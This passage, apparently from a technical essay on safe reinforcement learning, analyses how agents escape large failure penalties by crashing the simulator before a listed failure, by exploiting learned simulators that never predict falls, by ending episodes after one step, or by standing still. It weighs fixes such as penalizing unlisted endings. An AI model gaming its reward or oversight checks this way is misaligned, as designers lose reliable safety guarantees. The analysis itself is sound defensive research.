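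Many current algorithms, including that of Thomas and colleagues, give the agent a bonus for varied actions, which keeps every action's probability above zero. If two actions differ in value by Δ and the bonus has weight α, the agent chooses the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(Δ/α)). At α = 1, this probability is 0.7% for a gap of 5 and 0.005% for a gap of 10. *Viability of Future Actions* proves that no finite penalty gives exact safety in this setting, but that a designer can make the remaining risk as small as desired. Once the penalty exceeds some finite size, the most likely action in each recoverable state is safe, so the designer can deploy a policy that always takes it.

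Whether a large penalty is enough also depends on its shape. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, typically match a strict limit only as their weight goes to infinity. Exceeding the limit by 0.01 adds a penalty of only 0.0001 times the weight, so a small violation can remain worthwhile. A fixed penalty for entering a failure state doesn't have this weakness.

### An exit just before the failure

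This example uses the same numbers, with rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10. A reckless agent earns 1 per step for ten steps and then reaches a listed failure. A safe agent earns 0.05 per step forever, for a return of 0.05/0.01 = 5. Suppose the reckless agent can crash the simulator after collecting its tenth reward, just before the failure.

| Path | C = 0.106 | C = 1 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
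| Reckless, then a listed failure | 0 | −81 | −9,034 |
| Reckless, then an unlisted exit | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Safe forever | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without the exit, the safe path has the higher return even at the smallest C, as the bound implies. Adding the exit gives the reckless path the higher return in every column, because its return never includes C. Six reckless steps are already worth 5.9, so leaving at any point from then on, not just at the last moment, returns more than the safe path.

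The broken assumption is that every reckless run of this kind reaches a listed failure within H steps. The designer chose H based on how quickly the disaster follows, and overlooked a way for the run to end before the disaster happens.

The error is easy to miss because the theorem remains true. It defines an irrecoverable state as one from which every sequence of actions leads to a state on the list. If the agent can reach an exit, at least one sequence avoids the list, so the state before the exit counts as safe. The optimal policy still "always takes safe actions", but speeding towards a pedestrian and crashing the simulator now count as safe actions.

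The other proofs have the same gap, because their definitions of safety don't rule out ending the run early. Massiani and colleagues call a state recoverable if the agent can avoid the failure set forever from there, and stopping the run meets that condition. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in a listed unsafe state, so any other ending counts as safe.

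*The Weakest Link* (2026) applies the large-penalty argument to training language models to reason. As the penalty grows without limit, any policy whose return stays finite must have zero probability of entering the penalised region. The paper assumes that at least one such policy exists and suggests checking this with example answers from a model trained by imitation. An exit would make that check easier to pass, since a policy that always ends the episode before incurring the penalty has a finite return. The check can therefore show that the constraint can be met, but not that the agent will meet it in the intended way.

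### Falls that the simulator never predicted

A penalty can also fail when the episode doesn't end. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. A policy can train on these predictions instead of in a physics engine. One part predicts the robot's next state, and another predicts whether the episode has ended. During training, the robot counts as fallen only if the second part predicts a fall.

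Singh rebuilt the simulator and trained it on the 200 seconds of simulated walking that the original developers had released. The recording contains no falls. Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators then went into a separate MuJoCo model of the robot, with these results:

- In the learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, which is one episode.
- In the physics model, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.
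- The policies' predicted returns were 3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the developers' released simulator, which fell in only 10% of episodes.

Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 1,000 for falling. If the model predicts a fall in 0.2% of episodes, the average penalty during training is 2 per episode, even though a robot that falls every time should receive 1,000. If the predicted rate is zero, the agent receives no penalty, however large the designer makes it. The second theorem of Thomas and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the model's predictions include the true next state.

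When the simulator can't represent a fall, the agent doesn't need to end the episode to escape the penalty. A real robot would be on the ground, but the simulated episode continues and the agent keeps collecting reward for walking. Penalizing every ending wouldn't help, because the fall doesn't end the episode. The designer would have to train the simulator on falls or test policies somewhere that can represent them. Even training on falls may not be enough. When Singh gave the simulators the true motion from just before a real fall, they predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in 0% to 12% of cases, and the developers' own simulator missed all eight falls in its test.

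The gap between 0.2% and 100% is large, but the evidence has limits. Singh built the physics model by hand and used no real robot. The developers' own policy fell only once in 80 episodes in that model, so the model was at least suitable for walking. The explanation for the failures is an after-the-fact diagnosis, and Singh did not test different fall penalties. A larger penalty could have had some effect in a simulator that predicted occasional falls, but at a predicted rate of 0.2%, it would have to be about 500 times as large to lower the agent's expected return as much as the original penalty would with accurate predictions.

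In the same audit, an agent clearly ended its episodes to escape a penalty. Singh trained another simulator, with five prediction heads, on six million steps of physics data. The reward included a penalty for disagreement among the five predictions, meant to keep the policy out of unfamiliar situations. This penalty outweighed anything the policy could earn by walking, so, as in the tasks with a negative reward per step, the policy did best by ending episodes as quickly as possible. Over 2,000 updates, the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh traced part of the problem to mistakes in the simulator's training, which scaled the robot's state differently from the developers' code and covered only a fraction of the data.

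### Charging endings by default

One general fix is to penalise every ending that the designer has not listed as acceptable. If the exit in the reckless example carries the same penalty as the listed failure, the reckless path is worth 0 again and the safe path is better. The designer still has to write a list, but mistakes in it do less damage. A disaster missing from a list of penalised endings gives the agent a loophole, whereas if a harmless ending is missing from a list of acceptable ones, the agent avoids it and the designer will probably notice the lost performance.

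Control engineers use a strict version of this rule. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes giving an infinite penalty to anything outside an admissible set of states and actions. A solution exists only where some policy can stay inside the set whatever happens. If a random software fault could push any run outside the set, every policy would have an infinite expected penalty and the agent couldn't rank them. A large finite penalty would still let the agent rank them.

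A designer can also penalize endings without detecting them, by giving the agent a bonus for every step it continues. Adding C to each ordinary reward and giving 0 after the end ranks policies exactly as subtracting C per step after the end would. In the example, a bonus of 0.106 per step penalizes every ending by about 10.6, including endings nobody anticipated, because the bonus stops when the episode does. Simulated walking robots often have such an "alive bonus". Thomas and colleagues removed it from their tasks because it would have built the safety objective into the ordinary reward.

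The bonus works only if the algorithm treats the ending as a termination and receives the record of the run. It also penalizes finishing the task, so the reward for success must be large enough to compensate. If the training code might discard a record, the program that launched the run should assign that penalty whenever it gets no valid result back.

Another fix is to keep penalizing the agent for the time remaining after an episode ends early, as the power-grid competitions did. However, this penalty becomes small near the end of a fixed-length episode. With a penalty of 1 per missing step in a 1,000-step episode, ending at step 995 adds a penalty of only 5, so an agent could save its most reckless behaviour for the last few steps. Penalizing the agent forever, as in the proof by Thomas and colleagues, avoids this because the total penalty, measured from the moment of failure, is the same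 whenever the failure happens. In a fixed-length task, the designer can add a fixed penalty for the disaster itself.

A separate constraint is useful when the designer can tolerate some failures. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy under a 1% limit on discounted risk takes a failing action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes that action, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, taking the action with any probability gives the same return, so no penalty reliably produces the 10% the designer wants.

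But a constraint that covers only listed failures doesn't stop the reckless agent from using the exit, so it still gets its 9.6. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that designing a cost function can be as hard as designing a reward. The constraint would have to cover the exits themselves, for example by allowing at most 1% of runs to end in a way the code doesn't recognise. Extra reward then couldn't make up for exits beyond that limit, provided that the code counts every exit.

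### The cost to safe halts

The main objection to penalizing every ending is that it also punishes an agent for stopping safely. Suppose a robot faces a penalty of 1,000 for a catastrophe and a penalty of K for halting. If we ignore ordinary rewards, halting is better when the probability of catastrophe exceeds K/1,000.

| Charge for halting | The robot halts when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
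| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 20% |
| 1,000 | Never |

If halting carries the same penalty as the catastrophe, the robot does better on average by continuing, even at a 90% risk of catastrophe. The rule was meant to close loopholes, but it would then lead the robot to cause the catastrophe.

The simplest reply is to count safe halts as acceptable endings. This brings back an exit without a penalty, which the agent may use to avoid the task. In Singh's audit, policies trained in the two most damaged simulators never fell because they stood still and ignored every command. Their returns in the physics model ranked third and fourth out of nine. Singh then introduced a walking score on which standing still scores 0.069 and the developers' policy scores 0.942.

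Still, a robot that stops too often is a smaller problem than one that hides a disaster. If the halt is safe, the state before it was recoverable, and the proofs are right to count that state as safe. The designer has to make sure that the agent can't get the exemption by crashing the software or sending a false stop signal. A check that the robot is upright, at rest and out of the way would be better evidence than the agent's report that it has stopped.

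A designer can instead set a charge between zero and the catastrophe penalty, which determines how much risk the robot should accept before it stops. In the table, a charge of 50 corresponds to a 5% risk. That may be reasonable for a warehouse robot that could damage a box, but would be far too high for one that could injure someone. The same charge may be too small to deter the robot from crashing its software, so the code needs to distinguish a genuine halt from other endings.

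Where the simulator allows it, the best solution is to let the episode continue while the robot is stopped. The robot then earns the reward for standing still, perhaps 0 per step, and can move again when the danger has passed. The default penalty doesn't apply because the episode hasn't ended. The bound of Thomas and colleagues already treats stopping this way, since a car that brakes in time remains in a safe state and earns at least r_min per step. With C above the bound, even a car that stays parked forever, with a return of 0, does better than one that drives recklessly and ends the episode with a penalty.

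Continuing the episode also tests whether the halt was safe. If a car stops in a live traffic lane and another vehicle hits it ten seconds later, the simulator can record the collision and apply the catastrophe penalty. Ending the episode when the car stopped would have left the collision out of the return.
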